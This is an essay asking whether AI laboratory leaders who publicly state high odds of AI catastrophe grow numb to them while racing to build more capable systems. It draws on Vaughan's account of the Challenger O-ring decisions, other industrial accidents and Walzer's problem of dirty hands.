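# Do AI laboratories grow numb to the catastrophe odds they state? Normalization of deviance, habituation and dirty hands

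## The odds AI leaders state and the question of numbing

Several leaders of the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have publicly put a percentage on the chance that the technology will kill everyone or do harm on a similar scale. These companies, known as frontier laboratories, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Researchers' slang for the percentage is p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term had reached general news by September 2026, when *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) discussed it for Axios readers. A plainer name is stated catastrophe odds, meaning a probability of human extinction or comparable disaster from AI that a person gives in public. The leaders who state such odds are also racing, meaning that they keep building more capable systems at a pace that depends partly on what competitors do.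 Psychology, organizational research and ethics all bear on whether repeating the odds while racing makes people numb to them, but little of the evidence comes from inside the laboratories.

Elon Musk, who founded xAI, seems to have given his most recent clear figure in March 2025. When Senator Ted Cruz asked him how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity, Musk replied "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent", within five to ten years, according to The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us*. By July 2026 he had become vaguer. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), the interviewer put the 10–20% to him twice. Musk first answered that the risk was "not zero", then talked about the heat death of the universe. IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026) and NDTV's *Elon Musk Believes Humans Will Lose Control In A Decade*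 both reported that he had maintained the estimate, but in those exchanges only the interviewer stated the figure, and Musk neither repeated nor disowned it. In December, Vedomosti's *Маск* (2026) reported that he still counted AI among the things that could bring humanity to the edge of extinction, again without a percentage.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told an Axios conference in Washington in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". In an interview that CNN publicized on 13 September 2026, Anderson Cooper asked him for the percent chance that AI kills all humans. Amodei did not give one. According to The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*, he said he "used to talk in that way" because it was an easy way to express that there is some chance of things going wrong, "but it's not all that high". That is an odd way to describe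 a 25% chance. His estimate may have fallen during the year, or he may consider 25% not all that high, but it is unclear from the interview which.

He says he dropped the number because a flat 10% sounds like a roll of the dice, whereas the real chance is very low if the industry takes the right paths and higher than 10% if it takes the wrong ones. This is a fair point about how to think, but there is still an overall chance of catastrophe, which is the chance on each path weighted by how likely the industry is to take it. If, for illustration, the chance were 1% on the right path and 30% on the wrong one, and the industry had a one in three chance of going wrong, the overall chance would be just under 11%. Anyone with a view on all three quantities has an overall probability, even if he doesn't state it.

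Both men continue to build AI. Amodei published an essay the same weekend calling for a slower pace across the industry, and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him as saying "We need to slow down". This goes well beyond what Musk said in July. But Amodei was calling for a slowdown rather than a halt, and he told Cooper that going too slowly would also be dangerous.

### How large the numbers are

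A percentage risk over a decade is easier to grasp beside a risk that regulators already manage. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. His figure is the most convenient for this comparison because it is for a specific harm and period, unlike Amodei's 25%.

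If humanity has exactly a 10% chance of not surviving a ten-year period, and the risk is the same every year, then the annual risk *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.9, which gives *p* ≈ 1.05%. That is about 100 times the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for core damage, an accident that overheats and damages the nuclear fuel.

The harms differ enormously in size. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 was a core-damage accident, and nobody died in it. Extinction would kill more than eight billion people, so a 1.05% annual chance of it amounts to over 80 million expected deaths a year.

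The factor of 100 may mislead, though, because it compares one reactor with the whole AI industry. The United States runs more than ninety power reactors, and if each were exactly at the benchmark, the chance of core damage somewhere in the country would be about 0.9% a year, close to the AI figure. Compared this way, the two risks differ almost entirely in the size of the harm. The two probabilities also come from different methods. Nuclear engineers calculate theirs from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, while Hubinger's is a personal judgment about something that has never happened.

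The annual risk also depends on the time horizon. Musk's answer to Cruz implies between 1.05% a year (10% over ten years) and about 4.4% (20% over five). Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, has given roughly 10% over three decades, according to IBTimes UK, which is only 0.35% a year. Even this is 35 times the benchmark for a single reactor. If someone believed any of these figures and felt little about them, that lack of feeling would at least need explaining.

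### What can fade while the number stays the same

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence, as when people who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains. Numbing is broader and covers any loss of feeling or action in response to a risk whose estimated size has not fallen. Someone who worries less after learning that a danger is smaller than they thought is responding to new information, not growing numb. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the related term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which an organization comes to accept what once counted as a warning by its own standards.

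A leader could go on saying "10%" for years while his beliefs, feelings or actions changed. He might stop believing the estimate and repeat it out of habit. Strictly, this is not numbing, since his real estimate has fallen, but it looks the same from the outside. He might still be willing to bet at those odds but no longer lie awake over them. Or he might do less in response to the same number than he once did, with fewer delays, fewer refusals and less money for safety.

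Of these, the loss of action is the most serious, and the loss of feeling is the easiest to overrate, because dread is a poor guide to whether someone is handling a danger well. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wants people to face the risks "squarely and without illusions" and warns against thinking about them in a quasi-religious way. On that view, losing dread could be an improvement, as long as the precautions stay in place. But a numb person could also claim to be facing the risks squarely and without illusions.

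Musk's July interview shows how hard it is to tell changes in feeling, belief and action apart. The interviewer reminded him that he had signed a call for a slowdown in 2023 and said he now seemed very relaxed. Musk replied that he had come round to looking on the bright side, and a little later said his philosophy was "Let's enjoy the ride". By his own account, his feeling has changed. His belief about the odds may or may not have, since "not zero" could mean 20% or a tenth of a percent. As for action, he said he could not stop AI even if he wanted to.

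It also matters whose response is supposed to fade. Leaders choose how to word the odds, and they make the decisions. Staff hear the odds from colleagues every week and carry out the work, and they can leave. Audiences such as the public, journalists and legislators mostly hear the odds in the news and have no say over any laboratory. A finding about one group does not apply to the others without further argument.

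Staff departures can look like numbing. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, writing in a post reproduced by NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026) that neither company was acting responsibly. Hubinger's figure made headlines after this resignation, as McGreevy (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, and Hubinger stayed. If people who respond as Coxon did tend to leave, a laboratory's remaining staff will look calmer each year even if no individual has become calmer. Only evidence that follows the same people over time can distinguish this effect from numbing.

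Audiences present a different difficulty, because they can keep hearing a number after the leader who stated it has stopped using it. Readers of the July coverage took Musk's 10–20% as a new statement, although he had avoided restating it.

### Four explanations, and how to tell them apart

Numbing is one reason why someone might state high odds of catastrophe and keep developing AI. At least three others would produce much the same behaviour on an ordinary day.

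On the **numbing** account, a person once responded to the risk in proportion, but the response weakened as warnings accumulated and no disaster came. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue for an organizational version of this. They contrast it with the "amoral calculator", a decision-maker who weighs the costs and benefits of breaking a safety norm and knowingly goes ahead. In their account, nobody has to act in bad faith or even notice the change. Their argument rests on an analogy with three past disasters, chosen because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. Publicly stated odds also don't quite fit the theory. NASA's managers sincerely believed the Challenger launch was safe, whereas a chief executive who publicly says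 25% plainly does not believe that about AI, so any numbing must lie in what he feels or does about the number.

**Reasoned acceptance** means that the person has thought about the risk and concluded that taking part makes it smaller, because others would build the same thing less safely. Amodei told Cooper that if "we go too slow", the wrong people will be in charge of the technology, and the probability of things going wrong becomes very high. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% with a careful laboratory at the frontier and 12% without it, the 10% is no reason for that laboratory to quit. The argument therefore depends on the second number, which leaders seldom state. Several laboratories can also make this argument about one another, but they cannot all be the careful one. Musk's history casts some doubt on the argument too. He told The Economist that he created OpenAI as a counterweight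 to Google, that Anthropic then split off from OpenAI, and that this accelerated AI, which he had not intended. Even if taking part does reduce the risk, the philosopher Michael Walzer's argument about dirty hands implies that the person who takes part may still have done wrong.

**Strategic talk.** AI leaders may state the odds to get something, such as regulation, investment or attention. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, reports Amodei calling for heavier regulation of AI, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*, points out that Musk was raising billions for xAI while he gave the warning. The weakness of this explanation is that it can fit opposite behaviour. If high odds attract attention, the retreat of both men from percentages in 2026 counts against it. But a company with shareholders to reassure has reasons to sound less alarming,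 so the retreat can also count in its favour. To be worth testing, the explanation has to predict which odds leaders will give to which audience.

A leader acting under **constraint** carries on because one laboratory cannot stop the race alone, without thinking it good that anyone carries on. Musk relies on this argument more than any other. In October 2026, according to AiF's *Маск заявил о риске гибели цивилизации из-за нейросетей*, he said on Walter Isaacson's podcast that he could not halt AI by himself and had therefore chosen to take part rather than watch. But constraint explains only why quitting would achieve little, and gives no reason to join. Musk also told The Economist that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", since the most likely outcome is abundance. Someone who carried on only because of constraint would press it. His answer, though hedged,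 fits a different kind of acceptance, in which a leader weighs the risk against the benefits without claiming that taking part reduces it.

The explanations come apart when circumstances change:

| Explanation | After a serious warning or accident | When rivals or a government offer a joint slowdown | In private, compared with public statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbing | The response is weaker than it was to earlier warnings of the same size | The person is slow to take the offer up, or sees no urgency in it | The same odds, with less distress and less planning than in earlier years |
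| Reasoned acceptance | Odds and plans both move, and the laboratory has a stated point at which it would stop | The person accepts if the deal binds the less careful builders | The same odds, with an estimate of what would happen if the laboratory withdrew |
| Strategic talk | Public language changes more than conduct does | The person welcomes the idea and resists terms that cost market position | Different odds, depending on who is listening |
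| Constraint | Alarm stays high, but the laboratory does little on its own | The person accepts quickly, having worked to bring the offer about | The same odds, with frustration at being unable to stop |

The leaders' proposals offer some early evidence. Amodei asked the government to bring the companies into one room so that they could discuss pace without breaking antitrust law. Constraint predicts such a request, but reasoned acceptance would also allow it. Fortune (2026) also reported Musk's proposal for a call between the leading companies every few weeks. He told The Economist that rivals should get a week or two to test each new model before release. That is a small burden relative to a risk of 10–20%, but it would fit a much lower private estimate equally well. The incidents and pauses of 2026 are a better test, because they forced laboratories to sacrifice some safety or some speed.

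Unlike the other three explanations, which can be true of a person at a single moment, numbing is a claim about change over time. No single interview can establish it, however flippant the answers. Different explanations can also apply to the same person at different times. A leader might have accepted the argument about careless rivals years ago, after real thought, and not reconsidered it since, despite repeated warnings that should have made him check whether his laboratory was still the careful one. He would give the same reasons today as he did then, and the difference would show only in a dated record of what he did after each warning.

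## How NASA came to accept O-ring damage

After nearly every space shuttle flight, engineers took apart the recovered booster rockets, measured the damage to the rubber seals and wrote down why the next launch could go ahead. This left a dated record of what people did after each warning. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, published much of this record later that year.

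Diane Vaughan expected to write about misconduct when she went to the archive behind the commission's report. She told Hond (2025), in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the report had seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind". She changed her mind after reading the documents, and in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she argued that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules and had sincerely come to regard the damage as acceptable. If she is right, *Challenger* is a well-documented case of people losing their response to a danger, but it isn't one if the managers knowingly gambled.

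### The joint and its first damage

Each booster came in steel segments that workers stacked at the launch site, connecting them at "field joints". At each joint, the rim of one segment fitted into a slot in the next. Two rubber O-rings, each about 0.28 inches (7 mm) thick, ran around the joint to keep hot gas in, and putty shielded them from the heat. At ignition, the rising pressure was supposed to compress the air behind the putty and push the primary ring into the gap, sealing it. The secondary ring was a backup. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch either ring.

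Some engineers had doubts about the joint before the first flight. In 1977 the contractor, Morton Thiokol, tested a motor case by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The joint should have tightened, but it opened by up to 0.052 inches. Thiokol's engineers thought this would cause no serious trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign, the first of which warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The commission found no reply to either memo.

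The second shuttle flight, STS-2, returned in November 1981 with 0.053 inches burned from a primary O-ring, the deepest primary-ring erosion ever found in a field joint on a recovered booster. Nobody raised the erosion at the headquarters review for the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system. Thiokol blamed holes in the putty and began testing how workers applied it.

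Further tests persuaded Marshall's managers in 1982 that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened. That December they moved the joint from "Criticality 1R", for parts whose failure could be fatal but which had a backup, to "Criticality 1", for those without a dependable backup. NASA required backups on such systems, so the shuttle needed a waiver to keep flying. Michael Weeks of NASA headquarters signed one on 28 March 1983, a week before STS-6. He later told the commission that people had thought the booster "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". Several managers still believed that the secondary ring would work unless the parts fitted unusually badly, although the official list contained no such exception.

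### How the damage acquired a safety margin

STS 41-B, in February 1984, came back with erosion in two joints, and this time Thiokol filed a problem report. Its engineers calculated that a jet of gas through the putty could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still held at 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi), which left a margin of about 5%. Marshall's tracking report therefore listed the erosion as no constraint on future launches.

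A later test raised the figure for survivable erosion to 0.125 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, told the commission that this gave a safety factor of two and a half. But he divided by 0.053 inches, the worst erosion seen in a field joint. Using the 0.090 inches considered possible in his own reviews, the factor was only 1.4.

The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, objected to calling this margin a safety factor. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it should carry without cracking, the design has failed rather than shown a safety factor of three, and nobody knows how deep the next crack will go. The O-rings, likewise, were not meant to erode at all. Thiokol's erosion formula was a curve fitted to scattered data, with some points at twice the value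 the curve gave.

One of NASA's safety checks was probably making the damage more frequent. Technicians tested each joint by pumping air between the two rings, and the air could blow holes in the putty. They had raised the test pressure because, at lower pressures, the putty could hold the air and hide a bad seal. Only one field joint problem occurred in the first nine flights, but after the test pressure rose to 200 psi, more than half the missions had one. Engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol knew about the connection and accepted more erosion in exchange for more certainty that the ring was seated, which was a defensible trade-off if erosion was harmless.

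Vaughan found the same sequence again and again. A sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers analysed it, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each acceptance became a precedent for the next.

### The cold flight and the failed seal

STS 51-C flew on 24 January 1985 with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch yet. For the first time, hot gas got past the primary ring in a field joint, and this happened in both boosters. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, found blackened grease between the rings, spanning 80 degrees of the circumference in one joint and 110 degrees in the other. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made the leak more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way, but called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". It also described the cold as the worst temperature change in Florida's history, which made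 a repeat sound unlikely.

That spring Thiokol tested how quickly a squeezed ring regained its shape when the metal moved away from it. In flight, the seal had to work within a fraction of a second. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact, but at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

The worst damage of all then came on a warm flight, STS 51-B, which launched in April 1985 at 75°F. When workers opened one of its nozzle joints in June, they found that the primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum of 0.090. The secondary ring had held, but 0.032 inches of it had burned away. Mulloy imposed a "launch constraint", which required someone to fix the problem or justify flying with it, and then waived it for six flights in a row. He explained that the limit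 was based on a ring that had sealed, and that the old, gentler leak test had probably missed a defective one. Sally Ride, the astronaut on the commission, suggested that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the field joints should have been suspect too.

By then some of Thiokol's engineers were alarmed. Boisjoly wrote to his vice president on 31 July that a similar failure in a field joint would be a "jump ball" and could end in loss of life. In October Robert Ebeling began a report on the team working on the seals with the word "HELP!" In December his colleague Brian Russell drafted a request to close the problem in the tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. When Rogers asked why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before *Challenger* flew. Mulloy later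 testified that this entry was a mistake.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. That evening, Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a teleconference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

The evidence the engineers presented was thin. Boisjoly argued that the black grease from the coldest flight showed the effect of cold. Someone pointed out that STS 61-A had also leaked, at 75°F. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't.

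A better analysis was possible that night. Participants compared only the flights that had damage, and among these temperature made no obvious difference. The commission later added the flights without damage. Field joints had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. One of those twenty should not count, because its boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. If temperature had played no part, the chance that the four coldest of the remaining 23 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 250. This figure somewhat overstates the case, because the dividing line was drawn after the data were known, but it is far stronger evidence than the colour of the grease.

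Mulloy disputed the reasoning. He said that NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature, and that Thiokol was proposing to create one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. With a 53°F limit, he said, NASA might have to wait until April to launch. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection.

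Thiokol then asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they could see that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior Thiokol executive in the room, told Lund "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision, and Thiokol recommended launching. Lund told the commission that he had always had to prove to Marshall that the motor was ready to fly, but that night he had found himself trying to prove that it would fail, and he couldn't. He noticed the reversal only days later.

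Mulloy called Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, at about 11:30 that night. They discussed rough seas that might cause NASA to lose the boosters' parachutes. Mulloy did not mention the O-ring issue, which he considered settled at his own level.

The commission traced the *Challenger* accident to the seals in the joint between the two lowest segments of the right-hand booster. That joint was at about 31°F when the shuttle lifted off.

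### Vaughan's three causes

Vaughan's explanation starts with the engineers and managers who worked on the joint. Over repeated analyses and launches, they came to agree that the damage was understood and tolerable. By 1985 they were judging new damage by whether it fell within past experience, which by then included a good deal of damage. Mulloy described a launch constraint as a check that the latest observation was "within our experience base".

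The engineers who objected partly shared this view. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with continuing to fly in normal conditions, because tests showed the secondary ring staying in contact for the first 170 milliseconds. Even the limit that Thiokol proposed the night before the launch reflected the same thinking. The engineers chose 53°F because it was the coldest temperature at which the shuttle had flown, even though the leak on that flight had frightened them.

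Vaughan's next cause is production pressure, meaning pressure from schedules, money or rivals that makes safety work look like delay. Cost was the biggest factor when NASA chose Thiokol in 1973, and by the 1980s NASA had promised Congress a shuttle that would fly often and cheaply. Vaughan argues that this pressure had become part of ordinary working life, so people could give in to it without feeling that they were trading safety for speed. Feynman wrote that in such conditions engineers altered the criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments" so that flights could still go on time.

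She also blames structural secrecy, in which the division of labour and the hierarchy keep safety information from decision-makers even when nobody hides it. After the cold flight, Marshall's projects office received an 18-page analysis that mentioned temperature, but headquarters received a single page that left it out. On the morning of the launch, Marshall's director heard only that some people at Thiokol had worried about the weather and that the matter had been resolved. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight.

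Secrecy explains less than the other two causes, though. In August 1985, headquarters received a history of the erosion that the commission later judged detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. But the history came with a recommendation to keep flying, which headquarters followed.

### Did they follow the rules, or gamble?

Vaughan stresses that the waivers that look damning in the commission's report were part of NASA's normal procedure. Managers documented their reasons, held the reviews and obtained the contractor's written approval. They also had no temperature limit to break. A witness responsible for checking ice on the shuttle's fuel tank told the commission that his team had not reported the booster temperatures because the launch criteria did not require it.

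But her claim is too strong if it means that nobody broke any rules. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to the program manager's office, and Marshall did not. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, also argued that night that NASA should not launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature the motor was qualified for. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald called this reading "asinine", because such a large mass of fuel would stay warm for hours even in extreme cold. Mulloy was following a rule, but his reading made it nearly useless for protecting the seals.

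*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarizes the commission as concluding that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. The dispute is over which of the two is true. A manager who knew was gambling, while one who should have known but didn't may have been the kind of person Vaughan describes.

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought Vaughan was too lenient on the managers. In the 1999 edition of his book *Normal Accidents*, he argued that the decision was an exercise of organizational power and that talk of culture obscured this. The testimony about the caucus supports him. Mason did not ask the engineers to vote, and Boisjoly had no say in the final chart. The Online Ethics Center, which publishes teaching material on engineering ethics, also attributes Lund's reversal to pressure from NASA and his own management. Boisjoly thought the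 managers were under great pressure and had decided wrongly, but he accepted their right to decide.

Vaughan had partly answered Perrow in advance, in a 1997 article on what she called the "trickle-down effect". She placed power higher up, with the politicians and NASA administrators whose decisions about money and schedules had shaped everyone's work for years. On her account, the managers in the teleconference were applying NASA's usual demand for numbers to engineers who had none, and they need not have suppressed a danger they recognized. Hardy's statement that he would not overrule Thiokol is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the managers were determined to gamble.

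This account is convincing for the years from 1981 to 1985, but less so for the half hour in Utah when Thiokol's managers heard their own specialists say that the seal might fail and set the warning aside. The managers' power settled the argument that night. But Mason could ask Lund to think like a manager instead of an engineer only because years of accepted damage had made launching the default. Normalization was largely why the engineers had to prove the launch unsafe.

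### Odds a thousandfold apart

Feynman asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a shuttle flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and its crew. Working engineers said roughly 1 in 100, and management said 1 in 100,000. He observed that management's figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Engineers disagreed among themselves. For the main engines alone, engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, while those at Marshall estimated 1 in 300. An independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100, and NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000. The closer people were to selling or running the shuttle, the safer they tended to think it was. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost the shuttle on two of them, or about 1 in 68.

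Feynman could not tell whether the managers believed their number. They might have wanted to reassure the government and keep their funding, or they might have been sincere and badly out of touch with their engineers. Vaughan's theory holds only if they were mostly sincere.

The leaders of AI laboratories state high odds of catastrophe. If Vaughan's process is at work there, as Barkett and colleagues argue, it makes going ahead at those odds normal.

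The closest parallel in the *Challenger* record is the Criticality 1 listing. From December 1982, this NASA document stated that a leak at the joint would mean "loss of mission, vehicle and crew". Managers waived the requirement for a backup and kept flying, even though the warning's wording never softened. They could still tell themselves, however, that a leak was very unlikely.

Normalization of deviance also needs a standard to deviate from. NASA had one, since the O-rings were not supposed to burn. A chief executive who puts the odds of catastrophe at 10% and carries on has broken no rule unless his company had said it would stop at 10%. The theory therefore applies more naturally to a laboratory's written commitments than to its leaders' stated odds. Evidence for it would be a laboratory setting a limit, getting a result that crossed it, and then arguing that the result was acceptable.

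### Other disasters, and organizations that had none

*Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and broken the edge of the left wing. The tank was not supposed to shed foam, but it had done so on flight after flight, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance matter. The accident closely resembles the O-ring case, and it happened seven years after Vaughan's book came out. Hond reports that the investigation's findings resembled those on *Challenger*, but they are not fully independent support for her theory because the investigators had brought Vaughan in to help.

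Normalization of deviance explains the Three Mile Island accident less completely. A relief valve had been leaking for weeks, so the operators were used to high temperature readings in the pipe beyond it. When the valve stuck open, they discounted the reading that indicated the problem. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve failure at another plant had prompted a warning within the company that designed both reactors, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. Normalization and structural secrecy both played a part. But Perrow, who built his theory of "normal accidents" on this case, argued that such a complex and tightly connected system will sometimes fail even when nobody has relaxed a standard.

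The Boeing 737 MAX resembles the AI case more closely, because its regulator had estimated alarming odds. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 after flight-control software repeatedly pushed its nose down, killing 189 people. Within weeks, analysts at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, relying on a notice that told pilots what to do. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed the following March, killing 157.

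The estimate was new and the FAA acted on it, though not strongly enough, so this does not look like gradual normalization. It shows that officials can go ahead despite bad odds, without years of habituation, because they trust a temporary safeguard. Some of the secrecy was also deliberate rather than structural. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

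It is hard to judge from cases like these how widely the concept applies. In 2023, Sedlar and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of normalization of deviance in high-risk industries. The recurring themes were the normalization of risk, production pressure, organizational culture and the absence of bad consequences, which is close to Vaughan's own list. But researchers who look for her concept in an accident report are likely to find the causes she named. The reviewers described their framework as preliminary and called for research using primary data.

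Disaster histories, even if they all agree, leave out the organizations that had no disaster. Suppose 100 organizations relax their standards as NASA did, and two of them suffer a catastrophe. Investigators will write long reports about those two, find normalization in both, and learn nothing about the other 98. To judge how dangerous normalization is, we would need to know how often it ends harmlessly and how often disasters happen without it. Studies of high-reliability organizations look at places that seldom fail, and experiments on near misses can test whether a lucky escape makes people bolder, but neither measures those rates.

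Feynman made one useful comparison within NASA, finding that standards had slipped in the same way for the shuttle's main engines. The original rule was roughly that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice the time being certified. When cracks appeared in the turbine blades, NASA certified the blades for 1,375 seconds at full power, the time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. It also stopped counting a crack as a failure unless the blade broke. No shuttle was ever lost to its main engines, so an investigator who began with disasters would never have looked at them.

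Feynman found no sign of slipping standards in the flight software, although the software group belonged to the same agency and worked to the same launch schedule. Programmers checked each new line of code, then each module, then the whole system, and a separate group tried to find faults in the finished product, as a suspicious customer would. They treated any error found at that stage as very serious and traced it to its origin, and there had been only about six. The software's errors turned up in tests, where they did no harm and nobody could dismiss them by pointing to a successful flight. Even so, managers had recently suggested cutting back the testing, arguing that it was no longer necessary so late in the shuttle's history.

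## What knowing wrongdoing does to the person who does it

According to Vaughan, NASA's managers did not think they were doing anything wrong. Philosophers also debate the case of leaders who know they are doing wrong and believe they have to. They call this the problem of dirty hands, after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a Communist leader says he has plunged his hands into "filth and blood" and asks whether anyone can govern innocently. Someone has dirty hands if he does something wrong because it is the best option or a necessary one, and is still guilty of it.

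Michael Walzer (1973) gave the problem of dirty hands its name and modern form in *Political Action*. He joined a debate over whether a person can ever face a choice in which both options are wrong. Thomas Nagel thought so, but Richard Brandt thought careful reasoning would always show that one option was right or that it did not matter which the person chose. Walzer sided with Nagel and argued his case mostly through two stories about politicians.

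### The corrupt deal and the torture order

In the milder story, a decent man is running in an election he ought to win. To win, he must promise the next four years of school construction contracts to a dishonest ward boss who controls local votes. The candidate hates the idea and puts off his aides when they remind him of it. He may think the deal is simply dishonest, suspect that he is tempted for his own sake rather than the campaign's, or remember that his supporters back him because they believe he would refuse such offers. Walzer thinks the candidate should make the deal if enough is at stake, and that his supporters should even want him in particular to make it, because he has scruples about it.

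In the other story, a politician wins office by promising to end a long colonial war that he has always opposed. He travels to the colonial capital to negotiate, and finds it in the middle of a terrorist campaign. Officials ask him to authorize the torture of a captured rebel leader who probably knows where the rebels have hidden bombs that will go off in apartment buildings within 24 hours. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, and he often said so while running for office. He gives the order anyway, to save the people in the buildings.

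Walzer holds that both men did the right thing and that both committed a wrong in doing it. This is stronger than the familiar view that a normally wrong act can be fine in special circumstances. He contrasts the politician who ordered the torture with St Augustine's soldier, who was sad about killing in a just war but did not think he had sinned. For Walzer, sadness is not enough for the politician, because he committed a crime against the prisoner that saving the people in the buildings does not cancel. Philosophers now use the term "moral remainder" for the wrong a person must still answer for after a justified choice.

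Walzer argues that a leader's guilt matters to the public because it needs leaders who will break a moral rule in an emergency but still take the rule seriously. A leader to whom the rule means nothing may give exactly the same order, so a leader's willingness to acknowledge his guilt and bear it is "the only evidence he can offer us" that the rule matters to him.

Walzer uses "guilt" to mean a belief as well as a feeling. He would not find the candidate's reluctance very interesting if the candidate avoided the ward boss only because the man made him feel unclean. The candidate must believe that he *is* guilty, which gives him something to answer for. Walzer also expects this belief to hurt, and to keep hurting after the decision.

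### From one wrong to a habit

Walzer describes each of his two politicians around the time of a single decision rather than over a career, and he offers no worked-out theory of gradual corruption. But three remarks he makes for other purposes together suggest how a leader's guilt might fade.

One concerns utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences. A simple utilitarian would say that the politician who ordered the torture has nothing to feel guilty about. R. M. Hare argued, more subtly, that guilt is useful because people who feel bad about breaking moral rules break them less often. Walzer replies that someone who accepts this explanation has no reason to believe he is guilty, so the feeling will tend to disappear. Some people might still feel guilty out of a kind of superstition, but this becomes less likely the more fully they accept the theory.

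Walzer also distrusts leaders who advertise their pain. His example comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, whose ideal politician does bad in order to do good and gives up his soul. This "suffering servant" says that nobody can know how much he suffers for doing his duty. Walzer agrees, because "he himself fixes the price he pays". Usually nobody else punishes politicians for breaking moral rules. Near the end of the essay, Walzer adds that they break these rules without ever being certain that they have found the best way to get the results they want, and that the rest of us don't want them to do this "too quickly or too often".

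Walzer does not draw this conclusion himself, but his remarks together suggest that a leader who has an argument that removes his guilt, chooses his own punishment and faces no outside penalty will probably break the rules more readily the tenth time than the first. If he punished himself less over the years, nobody else would be able to tell.

The Hungarian philosopher János Kis stated a theory of this kind. Tillyris (2019), in *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, quotes his warning that politicians risk "progressively losing the capacity to perceive the moral awkwardness" of their dirty-handed acts. Tillyris (2015), in *‘Learning how not to be good’*, had already used Kis's reasoning to continue the story of Walzer's candidate, whom he calls Ned. After making the deal and winning, Ned must decide whether to honour his promise to the ward boss and, before the next election, whether to make another.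 The first deal ended his clean record, but the second changes the kind of man he is much less, and the third less still. Refusing also becomes harder because he now has an office to lose, even if he wants it only for the public good.

Only the loss to Ned's picture of himself shrinks in this story. If the ward boss's friends build bad schools, the children in the tenth school are as badly off as those in the first. So Ned's growing ease is no evidence that his deals have become less harmful, although it may well feel to him as if they have.

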